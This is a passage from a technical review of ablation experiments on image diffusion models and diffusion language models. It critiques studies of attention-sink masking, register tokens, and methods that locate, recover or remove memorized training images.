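Wu and Summa had decided to treat changes in CLIP score below 0.002 as negligible. The interval in the first row lies entirely within that margin, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find a difference. ImageReward showed no significant loss from masking the top sink either. They also used BLIP2-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures, as a check that doesn't rely on CLIP, and found a change of +0.0001 (−0.0039 to +0.0040). (Another table in the paper gives the opposite sign for two of the CLIP changes, but they are so small that it hardly matters.)

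Masking the top five sinks lowered HPS-v2 by 0.0020, a small but statistically significant drop. CLIP scores rose slightly at the same time.

Several further tests support the main result less than they seem to. Using 32 prompts, Wu and Summa masked sinks only early, only midway or only late in sampling, and the CLIP score changed by at most 0.0006. They also weakened the sinks to varying degrees and replaced their values with zero or with an average over tokens, again without a significant change. But the interval for full suppression runs from −0.0034 to +0.0025, so 32 prompts are too few to rule out a change larger than Wu and Summa's own margin. To check that the suppression had worked, they measured attention to the first position in the sequence, which is almost never the top sink, so it isn't clear that these tests altered the real sinks at all.

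For a second architecture they used SDXL, whose U-Net has separate attention layers for the image and the prompt. They masked sinks in the middle block for 100 prompts:

| Attention in SDXL's middle block | CLIP score (95% interval) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Among image positions | +0.0004 (−0.0005 to +0.0014) | 0.045 |
| From image positions to the prompt | −0.0003 (−0.0019 to +0.0012) | 0.077 |

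Deleting the entire middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 does fairly little damage, so SDXL might tolerate almost any change to attention in its own middle block. Masking sinks in SDXL's outer blocks would be a more informative test.

The tests on Stable Diffusion 3 have a related weakness, because they mask sinks in at most three layers. The sink tokens stay in the residual stream, and heads in all the other layers can still read from them. Later layers might also make up for the change, as in self-repair. Even within layer 12, the top five tokens together receive between 31% and 42% of the attention, so masking only the top sink may leave others that can do the same job, like $u$ and $v$ in the $\max(u,v)$ example.

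### A different picture for the same prompt

The LPIPS values show that masking a sink does change the image. To test whether this effect is specific to sinks, Wu and Summa compared masking sinks with masking randomly chosen tokens. They used 64 prompts and harsher masking than in the main test. They ranked tokens by incoming mass averaged over heads, then masked the same top $k$ in every head of layer 12.

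| Tokens masked | LPIPS, sinks | LPIPS, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 |

In the example images, masking sinks changes the layout, viewpoint or style but keeps the requested subject, while masking random tokens leaves the picture close to the original. Wu and Summa conclude that sinks carry structured information about how the image develops.

The comparison matches only the number of tokens, so it doesn't establish that. A random token holds about 0.02% of the attention on average, and a top sink can hold hundreds of times as much. Masking the sink therefore redistributes far more attention, which alone could produce a larger change, whatever information the sink carries. Unless the draw was restricted to text, the random tokens are also mostly image patches, while the sinks are nearly all text. In a separate test, masking only text sinks gave an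 LPIPS of 0.160, and masking only image sinks gave 0.037. A better control would mask enough ordinary text tokens to match the sink's attention mass.

Guidance probably enlarges the effect too. LPIPS after masking rose almost in proportion to the guidance weight, from 0.07 at a weight of 3 to 0.19 at 7.5 and 0.31 at 12. We would expect roughly this pattern if masking shifts the estimates with and without the prompt by different amounts.

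Wu and Summa argue that masking just moves the model to another of the images it could normally produce, and they support this with FID, here computed between the images from the intact and the altered model instead of against real photographs:

| Change | FID from the original images |
|---|---|
| Guidance weight raised or lowered by 1 | 54 to 58 |
| New random seeds | 115 |
| Different scheduler | 331 |
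| Sinks masked | 432 to 996 |

In one passage, the paper calls the shift from masking comparable to the shift from new seeds or a change in guidance, but it ranges from nearly four to more than eight times the shift from new seeds. Elsewhere the paper compares it with the shift from changing the scheduler (the rule for stepping from noise to image), which is closer in size but still smaller. The gap may be wider than it looks, because small samples inflate FID and the reference values come from 100 images each, while the masking values come from 553.

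The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Masking the top sink in one layer changes each picture only moderately, yet it shifts the collection much more than using new seeds, which replaces every picture. The worst-pruned version of Stable Diffusion discussed earlier had an FID of just over 150 against real photographs. If the values for masking are comparable with ordinary FID, they are evidence against the claim that the altered model stays within its normal range. Measuring the FID of both sets against real images would help.

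Heavier masking also lowered the preference score more than masking random tokens did. The figures below are the change in HPS-v2 from masking sinks minus the change from masking the same number of random tokens:

| Tokens masked in every head of layer 12 | Difference in HPS-v2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.002 (−0.005 to +0.002) |
| 10 | −0.005 (−0.008 to −0.001) |
| 50 | −0.020 (−0.026 to −0.013) |

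CLIP scores did not change significantly even with 50 sinks masked. But the interval for the change runs from −0.008 to +0.004, and its lower end is four times as far from zero as the margin Wu and Summa set, so agreement with the prompt could have fallen by more than they consider negligible. Masking 50 tokens, most of them presumably text, must also block some that carry ordinary parts of the prompt, so the experiment no longer tests only the effect of sinks.

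### Sink positions and sink heads

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and an autoregressive model, Infinity-2B, which generates an image at 13 successive scales, from a single token up to full resolution.

In FLUX.1, the eighth text token is the top sink in 13% of heads, the last text token before the image begins in 6%, and the patch in the bottom-left corner of the image in 3%. The first token is the top sink in only 0.3%. In Infinity-2B, the first token is the top sink in 38% of heads and among the top five in all of them. In each model, a single token strongly dominates only 3–5% of heads. These heads are nearly the same across two quite different sets of prompts, though the tokens they attend to vary more in the diffusion models.

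Li and colleagues tried three interventions on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. They lowered the sinks' attention scores by 10 before the softmax, set the sinks' values to zero, or removed the heads' entire output (pruning). The table gives the average percentage change over four scores: GenEval's own score, a score on the longer prompts of the DPG benchmark, HPS-v2 and ImageReward.

| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
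|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to sinks suppressed | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Sinks' values set to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Heads pruned | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

As expected, removing a head does more damage than disturbing its sink, most clearly in FLUX.1, because removing the head also removes whatever it takes from other tokens. A head might attend to a sink across most of the image but still make an important contribution in a few places. The result shows that heads with strong sinks contribute something, but the sinks themselves may contribute very little.

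To test whether these heads matter more than others, Li and colleagues pruned different sets of heads in Z-Image:

| Heads pruned | GenEval | DPG | HPS-v2 | ImageReward | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 87.41 | 29.28 | 0.948 | |
| 50 with the strongest sinks | 72.94 | 87.06 | 28.98 | 0.913 | −2.36% |
| 50 at random (three runs) | 74.02 | 86.91 | 29.13 | 0.916 | −1.84% |
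| 50 with the weakest sinks | 74.32 | 87.02 | 29.07 | 0.921 | −1.60% |
| 100 with the strongest sinks | 71.44 | 86.87 | 28.69 | 0.810 | −5.84% |

Pruning 50 random heads does more than three quarters as much harm as pruning the 50 heads with the strongest sinks, so most of the loss comes from removing 50 heads of any kind. The large drop from pruning 100 heads has no random-pruning result to compare it with. Over 60% of that drop comes from ImageReward, a score that can be zero or negative, so a percentage change in it means little.

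In all three models, setting the sinks' values to zero did more harm than suppressing attention to them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry useful information. But zeroing also removes any fixed offset, as it did with LLaMA2's massive activations. Replacing each sink's value with its average over many prompts would show whether the harm comes from losing information.

Infinity-2B depends heavily on its first token, but only at the start:

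| First token removed from | GenEval | DPG | HPS-v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never removed | 64.56 | 81.84 | 29.68 | 0.976 |
| The 2nd scale on | 11.37 | 20.31 | 22.56 | −0.806 |
| The 3rd scale on | 22.78 | 35.73 | 24.67 | −0.355 |
| The 4th scale on | 53.82 | 65.45 | 28.38 | 0.455 |
| The 5th scale on | 62.90 | 73.87 | 29.20 | 0.855 |
| The 9th scale on | 63.35 | 78.23 | 29.58 | 0.973 |

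This looks like the collapse of a language model that loses its first token. In Infinity-2B, however, the first token also represents the whole image at the coarsest scale, and it is the only image token available when the model generates the second scale. Removing it therefore removes both a sink and the image information that the second scale builds on. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as showing how sensitive the model is to these pathways, not as isolating the effect of a sink.

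### Sinks in masked diffusion language models

Rulli and colleagues separate the effect of the sink from the effect of generating in a fixed order. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of placeholder tokens. At each denoising step it predicts a word for every remaining placeholder, keeps the highest-confidence predictions, and leaves the rest for later steps. Every token can attend to every other.

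These models have sinks too, but the sinks often move or disappear during denoising. In LLaDA-8B they tend to settle on punctuation, white space and the end-of-text token. In Dream-7B, whose training began from an autoregressive model, they usually move from right to left. In MMaDA-8B they mostly stay in place.

Rulli and colleagues masked the strongest sinks in every head and layer, a much broader intervention than masking up to three layers of Stable Diffusion 3. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

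| | Sinks masked | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| | 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| | 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| | 1 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| | 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 10 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

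Masking one sink destroys the autoregressive model's performance but barely affects the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues report a loss of under 1% for all three diffusion models, but Dream-7B loses three points on GSM8K. Masking ten sinks lowers the mathematics scores of LLaDA-8B and MMaDA-8B much more. They did not mask ten random tokens for comparison, so this larger loss may have little to do with sinks.

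The masking procedure also differed between the two kinds of model. For the diffusion models, Rulli and colleagues chose which tokens to mask from the previous step's attention, so the mask would have missed any sink that had since moved. For Llama, they used only the last token's attention. Missed sinks are unlikely to explain the whole difference in results, because MMaDA-8B also tolerates the masking and its sinks mostly stay in place. However, MMaDA-8B has fewer clear sinks to begin with.

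Rulli and colleagues suggest that the order of generation protects diffusion models when sinks are masked. If masking a sink lowers a model's confidence in a word, the model leaves that word blank and fills it in after more of the text is in place, whereas an autoregressive model has to choose the next word immediately. The researchers didn't test this, but one could check whether masking a sink delays the words that depended most on it.

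### Register tokens

If sinks absorb surplus attention, one could give the model an extra token for that purpose, called a register. A register is learned and takes part in attention, but it represents no part of the image or prompt, and the model discards its output.

Li and colleagues added one register to FLUX.1 without changing the existing weights. The GenEval score rose from 67.14 to 68.85 and the DPG score from 83.67 to 84.01. The register became the top sink in only 0.5% of heads, and the eighth text token was still the top sink in 12.44% of heads, down from 12.95%. If the improvement is real, the register's replacement of existing sinks is very unlikely to be the main reason.

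Registers can help much more when a model trains with them from the start. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, trained models on ImageNet photographs with and without registers. Their smaller models had these FIDs:

| The model generates | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 | 5.30 |
| Latents of an ordinary image autoencoder | 10.40 | 9.40 |
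| Features of a pretrained vision encoder | 6.58 | 7.48 |

Registers helped most in pixel space and made results worse in the third case. Their effect also depends on where they enter the network. In one 12-block pixel model trained for 120 epochs, adding registers from the fifth block onward reduced FID from 11.1 to 6.45, while using them in every block gave 11.9.

The registers didn't all learn the same role. Starodubcev and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each one to predict the image's class, and accuracy was about 90% for some registers and about 2% for others. The least informative registers had the largest vectors, and the paper calls them norm sinks. The term refers to the size of a token's vector, not to how much attention the token receives. A register can therefore store information about the whole image or hold large values, and removing all the registers at once wouldn't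 show which of these functions the model needed.

Some models already contain tokens that act as registers. JiT, a transformer that generates pixels, adds repeated copies of the class label to the sequence to specify what to draw. Starodubcev and colleagues found that some of these tokens become norm sinks and others encode general information about the image. In their smallest model, after 600 epochs, adding class tokens improved FID from 4.80 to 3.71, and adding registers with no class information instead improved it to 3.80. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having extra tokens rather than from the class information they carry.

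Researchers disagree about whether diffusion transformers have a problem that registers would fix. Starodubcev and colleagues found no image tokens with unusually large vectors in their models trained without registers, though such tokens appeared occasionally in large text-to-image models. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that these tokens do arise within diffusion transformers, and that adding registers improved performance but masking the tokens did not.

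*One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that diffusion language models also tolerate masking of their sinks. Adding a token that attends only to itself, but that every other token can attend to, still improved performance regardless of its position in the sequence. The paper proposes that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much information, and that a sink in a fixed position does this more reliably than one that moves.

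### Which outcomes depend on the sinks

Wu and Summa took their prompts from GenEval but didn't use its object detector, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. A CLIP score may hardly change if the prompt asks for four apples and the image shows three. They acknowledge this limit and restrict their claim to the scores they used.

Li and colleagues did use GenEval's score, and it is the one measure that fell noticeably when they removed the three main sink positions from FLUX.1:

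| Sink positions removed | GenEval | DPG | HPS-v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.14 | 83.67 | 29.62 | 0.954 |
| At every step | 64.81 | 84.19 | 29.46 | 0.964 |
| In the first half of sampling | 65.45 | 83.74 | 29.59 | 0.963 |
| In the second half | 64.95 | 83.77 | 29.48 | 0.962 |

The 2.3-point drop could be noise. With 553 prompts, a score near 67% has a standard error of about 2 points from one run and about 1 point from four runs. The gain from adding a register is no more certain. Still, a detector-based score could fall here while two of the other three scores rise, and CLIP scores might miss this kind of loss in Stable Diffusion 3.

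Li and colleagues report HPS-v2 multiplied by 100, so the extra loss of 0.020 from masking 50 sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 would be 2 points in their tables. Infinity-2B lost only 1.3 points on HPS-v2 when its first token was missing from the fourth scale onward, but its GenEval score fell by almost 11 points. The models and prompts differ, but a loss of 0.020 is probably too large to dismiss.

The experiments therefore give different verdicts for different outcomes:

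| Experiment | Not shown to need the sinks | Depends on the masked or removed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, top sink masked in one to three layers | Agreement with the prompt, by CLIP score; preference scores | Producing the same image from the same seed |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 10 or 50 sinks masked in one layer | CLIP score, with a wide margin of error | HPS-v2 |
| FLUX.1, three sink positions removed | DPG, HPS-v2, ImageReward | Possibly correct objects, counts and positions |
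| Infinity-2B, first token removed early | None of the four scores | All four, though the token also carries the coarse image |
| Masked diffusion language models, top sink masked everywhere | Most of their accuracy in mathematics and programming | Possibly a few points for Dream-7B in mathematics |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top sink masked everywhere | Neither test | Accuracy on both tests |

Running GenEval's detector on the images that Wu and Summa have already generated would show whether Stable Diffusion 3 needs its sinks to generate the right objects in the right numbers and positions.

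## Neurons held responsible for memorized images

Most of the ablations described so far tested image quality or prompt following, but ablation can also test for one specific behaviour. For a few hundred known prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces nearly the same picture from every seed, copied from its training data. Researchers call this memorization, and it matters because training images can be private or under copyright.

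In 2024, two groups stopped diffusion models from copying training images by switching off a very small part of the U-Net, and both concluded that they had found where the model memorizes images. A year later, one of the groups recovered most of the images from models altered by either method.

Both groups worked with 500 memorized prompts. For some, called verbatim prompts, the model reproduces the whole training image almost pixel for pixel. For the others, called template prompts, it reproduces the composition or one object but varies details such as the pattern on a phone case. Researchers usually measure similarity to the training image with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied pictures. In later work, a score above 0.7 counts as a copy.

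### Switching off neurons with NeMo

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for memorization neurons in the cross-attention layers, the only parts of the U-Net that read the prompt directly. A neuron here is one channel of the "values" that these layers compute from the prompt's token vectors. They searched only the downward path and the middle block, because switching off value layers on the upward path barely affected memorization. Switching off neurons in convolutional layers didn't prevent memorization either.

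The method, NeMo, needs a quick test for memorization that doesn't require finished images. With a memorized prompt, the model heads for the same picture whatever the starting noise, so its first step is unusually similar across seeds. NeMo subtracts the starting noise from the first noise estimate and compares the results for different seeds, using a standard measure of image similarity. It treats a generation as memorized if the highest similarity between two seeds is above 0.428, which is the average for 50,000 held-out prompts plus one standard deviation. It then works as follows:

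1. For each neuron, record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its activation on ordinary prompts.
2. Run the memorized prompt and compute $z = (a-\mu)/\sigma$ for each neuron, where $a$ is its activation. Set every neuron with $|z| > 5$ to zero.
3. If the similarity between seeds is still too high, lower the limit of 5 by 0.25 and try again. Each round also adds the most active neurons in every layer, because a neuron that always varies a lot can have a small $z$.
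4. Once the similarity is low enough, switch the chosen neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. Drop any that can stay on without the memorization returning.

For verbatim prompts, a median of 4 neurons remained after the last step, and switching them off almost eliminated the copying:

| Neurons set to zero | Similarity to the training image | Similarity between seeds | CLIP score |
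|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Chosen by NeMo | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

For 28 of the verbatim prompts, a single neuron accounted for the memorization. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Template prompts needed a median of 21 neurons, and about a third needed 50 or more. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off up to 750 of the neurons that NeMo had found and saw no significant change in FID, a measure of image quality, on ordinary captions.

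The random neurons are a weak control for the same reason as in the work on massive activations. NeMo selects neurons with unusually large activations. But the effect was also quite specific, since the new images still matched their prompts, which is harder to explain by the size of the change alone.

The number of neurons NeMo reports can understate how many the copying depends on, because step 4 keeps as few as possible. Suppose that copying a picture requires both neuron A and neuron B, and that NeMo has switched off both. It switches A back on, but the picture does not return because B is still off, so NeMo drops A from the list. When it switches B back on as well, the picture returns, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. A result of "one neuron" therefore means that switching off that neuron is enough to stop the copying, but other neurons may be just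 as necessary. Without step 4, the median was 26.5 neurons for verbatim prompts and 674.5 for template prompts.

### Pruning a shared set of weights

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, looked in a different part of the U-Net, the feed-forward networks of its transformer blocks. They adapted Wanda, a pruning method for language models. It gives the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score

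$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|H_j\|_2$$

where $H_j$ contains the values of input $j$ over a set of prompts. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is strongly active.

They computed these scores for ten memorized prompts in the second linear layer of each feed-forward network. For each output, they took the 1% of weights with the highest scores and kept those whose scores were higher than with an empty prompt. They then set every weight selected in the first few denoising steps to zero, which removed about 1% of the weights in these networks.

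Ten different groups of ten prompts led to largely the same weights. Each pruned model also copied less on memorized prompts that were not used to choose its weights, which is a stronger test than NeMo's neuron-by-neuron search for each prompt. Pruning changed FID on ordinary captions only slightly. Chavhan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 50 copies of each of 100 pictures. A known method for extracting training images recovered 8 of the pictures before pruning and none afterwards. They concluded that memorization resides in a compact and possibly unique subspace of the model.

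Small changes stopped the copying and left ordinary images intact, while the same number of random changes didn't stop it. These results seemed to support locality in 2024, but the two studies had located memorization in different layers, and changing either set was enough to stop the copying. A value neuron and a feed-forward weight can't both be the only place that holds a picture, but both could be part of the process that produces it from the prompt, so that disrupting either one would prevent the copy.

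### Recovering the images

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pictures were still in the pruned models. All five of NeMo's developers took part. The text encoder converts a prompt into 59,136 numbers, called an embedding. Kowalczuk and colleagues bypassed the encoder and adjusted these numbers directly, using an automatic search for values that would make the model produce a given picture without changing its weights.

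The table shows the share of pictures that the model copied in at least one of ten attempts:

| Model | Original prompts | Embeddings found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, after NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, after Wanda | 0% | 53% |

With NeMo, average similarity to the training image fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for the original prompts and rose to 0.91 for the new embeddings. With Wanda, it fell to 0.20 and rose to 0.76. The results for version 2.0 come from only 32 pictures.

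The search might put the picture into the embedding instead of finding it in the model. The embedding has room for it, since it contains far more numbers than the 16,384 in the latent that the U-Net produces. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirm that this can happen. With a long enough search, they made the intact model reproduce all of 100 ordinary photographs that it had not memorized.

The researchers therefore cut the search short. Within their limit, the model copied at most 2% of non-memorized pictures. Reproducing ordinary photographs reliably took about ten times as long, and even pictures that the model itself had generated took about four times as long. This large difference in how easily pictures can be recovered is good evidence that pruned models retain information about the memorized ones, but the exact percentages depend on where the search stops.

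### The route and the picture

Both results can be true in a simple network. A prompt activates neuron A, which activates a set of weights P that produces the image. A different input reaches P through neuron B.

```
prompt ───────► A ──┐
                    ├──► P ──► picture
other input ──► B ──┘
```

| Removed | Result for the prompt | Result for the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Copy | Copy |
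| A | Something else | Copy |
| P | Something else | Something else |

With the prompt alone, removing A looks the same as removing P. A is necessary for the route from this prompt to the picture, and P is necessary for the picture by either route. Only another input can tell them apart. (B is not a backup like $v$ in the $\max(u,v)$ example, because the prompt doesn't activate it.)

The neurons found by NeMo behave like triggers for copying. Hintersdorf and colleagues warned that these neurons start the copying and other parts of the U-Net carry it out, although their abstract calls single neurons "responsible for memorizing particular training samples". A single neuron is also unlikely to store a picture because a neuron in the first value layer has 768 incoming weights, one for each entry in a token's vector, while the picture's latent has more than 16,000 numbers. The two neurons that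 accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts were each linked to several different pictures.

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces memorization to a step before the U-Net, when the text encoder pads short prompts. The vectors in the unused positions are nearly identical to the one that marks the end of the text. All previously reported memorized prompts have fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 of these near-copies for the U-Net to attend to. The paper attributes much of the drop in exact copying in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to the removal of the near-copies. But version 2 models were also trained on data with fewer duplicate pictures, so comparing versions can't separate the two causes.

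### Does memorization have a location?

Showing that NeMo and Wanda missed the stored picture is different from showing that it has no particular location. Kowalczuk and colleagues became more confident about the second claim as they revised the paper. The title of the first version of *Finding Dori*, from July 2025, called memorization "Less Local Than Assumed". In October Kowalczuk and colleagues changed this to "Not Local". The 2026 title makes no claim about locality, but the abstract still describes memorization as "not inherently local". (In *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026), "localizing" has another meaning: finding which regions of a generated picture are copied.)

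Part of their evidence is that embeddings far apart from one another produce the same picture. They ran 100 searches from random points for embeddings that produce one memorized picture, and every search succeeded. The embeddings they found were even farther apart than the starting points. Another 100 searches that started from ordinary prompts also succeeded. This is strong evidence that more than a few inputs trigger a picture, at least this one. But we can't infer much from it about where the weights store the picture, because P in the network above could have a hundred neurons leading to it and still be in one place.

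They also compared activations inside the U-Net. If all 100 embeddings produced the picture in the same way, their activations should be similar. But in the value layers, the activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce different memorized pictures. In the feed-forward layers, they differed slightly less.

The result for the value layers was almost inevitable, because a value layer multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix and doesn't use the image. Embeddings that are far apart will therefore usually give values that are far apart. Layers that process the image are more informative. In those layers, prompts for different pictures produced clearly larger differences in activations than the 100 embeddings for one picture did, and the gap grew with depth. Kowalczuk and colleagues regard this as expected, because different pictures should lead to different activations.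 The same pattern would also appear if separate routes led to a shared later stage.

Checking whether localization methods agree is a more direct test. If a picture is stored in a particular set of weights, any good method should find roughly that set, whichever input it starts from. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran each method on pairs of embeddings for the same picture and divided the number of weights it selected both times by the number it selected at least once.

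For Wanda, this agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. These figures overstate NeMo's consistency because it selected no weights in three of the seven layers, and Kowalczuk and colleagues count two empty selections as perfect agreement. For both methods, selections agreed about as much across embeddings for the same picture as across prompts for different pictures.

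Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005, so even a value of 0.3 would be 60 times the chance level. Chavhan and colleagues found a large overlap between different groups of prompts and took it as evidence that all memorized pictures share a subspace. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the overlap was incomplete, and no larger for a single picture, and took it as evidence against locality. Their result counts against a separate set of weights for each picture, but it doesn't rule out a shared set that many memorized pictures use, or one that responds to text in general. Wanda compares memorized prompts with an empty prompt, so it may well select weights that any strongly worded prompt would use.

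NeMo and Wanda also select different weights, with NeMo's mostly in the first value layer and some of Wanda's at every depth. They could not have selected the same ones, because NeMo searches only value layers and Wanda only feed-forward layers. A fairer comparison would let both methods search all the layers and would also check their agreement on ordinary prompts. If they still selected different weights, the image might be spread across many weights, or each method might have found a different step in retrieving it. Even if they agreed, both could have found the same retrieval step and missed the weights that store the image.

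Pruning more of the model gives another kind of evidence. Kowalczuk and colleagues increased the share of feed-forward weights that Wanda removes and repeated the search on verbatim pictures:

| Weights removed | Pictures recovered | FID (intact model: 14.44) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

Recovery falls gradually, and only together with image quality. At 10%, the model also does worse on reworded versions of the memorized prompts. This suggests that the picture depends on weights also used for ordinary images, or at least that Wanda can't separate them. Repeating NeMo did not help. In five rounds, the researchers searched for new embeddings and switched off the neurons these activated, but each new search still recovered at least 99% of the pictures.

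### Changing the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues then tried to remove the memorized pictures without assuming they were stored in any particular place. They ran the memorized prompts through a pruned model to get substitute pictures with similar content but different details. Then they searched for embeddings that still produced the memorized pictures, and trained the whole U-Net to produce the substitutes from those embeddings. They repeated the search as the model changed, and also trained it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its general ability.

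After five passes through the memorized pictures, the search recovered far fewer of them than it did with other fine-tuning methods:

| Fine-tuning method | Pictures recovered by the search |
|---|---|
| ESD, designed to remove whole concepts | 98% |
| Concept Ablation, also for whole concepts | 97% |
| SISS, designed to remove single images | 39% |
| Training against searched embeddings | 2% |

The figure was 6% on Stable Diffusion 2.0. The procedure takes about two and a half hours on one A100 GPU for the 112 images that version 1.4 memorized verbatim.

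The result also strengthens the recovery experiment. The search no longer found the memorized pictures after the fine-tuning, so ease of reproduction probably doesn't fully explain why it found them before. Many are podcast covers or product shots, which might be easier to reproduce than ordinary photographs.

It is less clear whether the pictures are completely gone. When the researchers doubled the length of the search and started from random points, they recovered 29% of the pictures. But searches of the same length also reproduced 8% of pictures that the intact model had never memorized, when started from those pictures' captions. Training against longer searches reduced the share recovered from 29% to 5%.

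The effect of fine-tuning on other images depends on the measure. FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. But when PickScore, a learned preference score, was used to rank pictures from five models, the fine-tuned model's average rank was 3.19, worse than 2.61 for the intact model and 2.97 for NeMo. Further training on ordinary images improved its average rank to 2.74, and the search then recovered 3% of the memorized pictures.

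Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that this method's success supports the view that memorization is distributed over the whole model. The support is weak, because training that can change every weight would work whether the picture was stored in one place or many. They also report that LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding changes of limited complexity to its weight matrices, didn't fully remove the pictures. But they applied LoRA to all the fully connected layers, and in one version to the convolutions too. Since the changes weren't confined to a small part of the model, LoRA's failure is weak evidence about where the pictures are stored.

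A better test would be to put back the original weights of one block at a time in the fine-tuned model and repeat the search. If restoring a single block brought a picture back, that block would be sufficient to restore it, given the rest of the network. If many blocks had to be restored together, that would be much better evidence that the picture is spread out.

### When blocking the prompt is enough

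A company that runs an image generator may not care whether a memorized picture is still in the weights, as long as users can't get it out. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) likewise accepts that some memorized information may remain in the model. Its method steers each generation away from the memorized picture and towards a safe alternative.

Kowalczuk and colleagues agree that pruning is a useful first layer of protection against ordinary prompts. Their own search requires full access to the model's weights and code, which users of a hosted service don't have. They also tried a search restricted to actual text, which recovered no memorized pictures from the pruned models. Such a prompt may still exist, so a company relying on pruning should test many rewordings of each known prompt.

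Kowalczuk and colleagues set the stricter standard of removing the picture itself, because blocking the prompt is not enough if anyone can download the model or if someone has a legal right to have their photograph deleted from it.

Pruning can also reduce memorization without identifying where a picture is stored. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) removes the attention heads that contribute least at low noise levels from a diffusion transformer, then fine-tunes the rest. The pruning is meant to leave the model with too little capacity to memorize its training data. *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) concludes that pruning a small part of a model can largely reduce the risk of generating copyrighted content. This conclusion is about the model's output, so it could hold for ordinary prompts even if the pictures remain in the weights.

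## Ranking blocks and weights by the effect of removing them

Researchers used NeMo and Wanda to look for the components responsible for particular pictures. Others score every component, from single weights to whole transformer blocks, by how much removing it would change the output, then use the ranking to edit or shrink the model. Each score is for removing one component from an otherwise intact network, but the edits usually remove many at once.

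### A score for every weight

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, present a method called CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Models), which scores each weight for a given concept, such as "parachute". Let $J$ be a number that measures how strongly the network responds to the concept. CAD assumes that each weight contributes a fixed amount to $J$, whatever happens to the others:

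$$J \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if weight $i$ stays and 0 if it is set to zero. One could find the contributions $\alpha_i$ by zeroing random sets of weights many times and fitting a regression. An earlier method of this kind needed 100,000 measurements to explain a single prediction of an image classifier, which would take far too long with a diffusion model. CAD estimates the contributions from the gradient instead:

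$$\alpha_i \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

The derivative gives the rate at which $J$ changes when the weight changes slightly, and multiplying it by $w_i$ estimates how much $J$ would fall if the weight were set to zero. Scoring all the weights takes one forward and one backward pass. The estimate is exact only if $J$ changes linearly as the weight goes to zero. For example, if $J = w^2$ and $w = 3$, the estimate is 18, but setting $w$ to zero lowers $J$ by only 9.

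To check the approximation, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed small random sets of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand times. The predicted and actual changes in $J$ correlated well. But zeroing a small random set barely disturbs the network, and a linear approximation works best for small disturbances. The check doesn't cover the edits described below, which zero the weights with the most extreme scores.

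### Erasing a concept

For erasing, $J$ is the squared difference between the noise estimate for the concept and the estimate for an empty prompt. Zeroing the weights with high positive scores should bring the estimate for "parachute" closer to the estimate for an empty prompt. A network whose estimates did not depend on the prompt would also have a $J$ of zero, so the effect on other concepts matters as much as the effect on the target.

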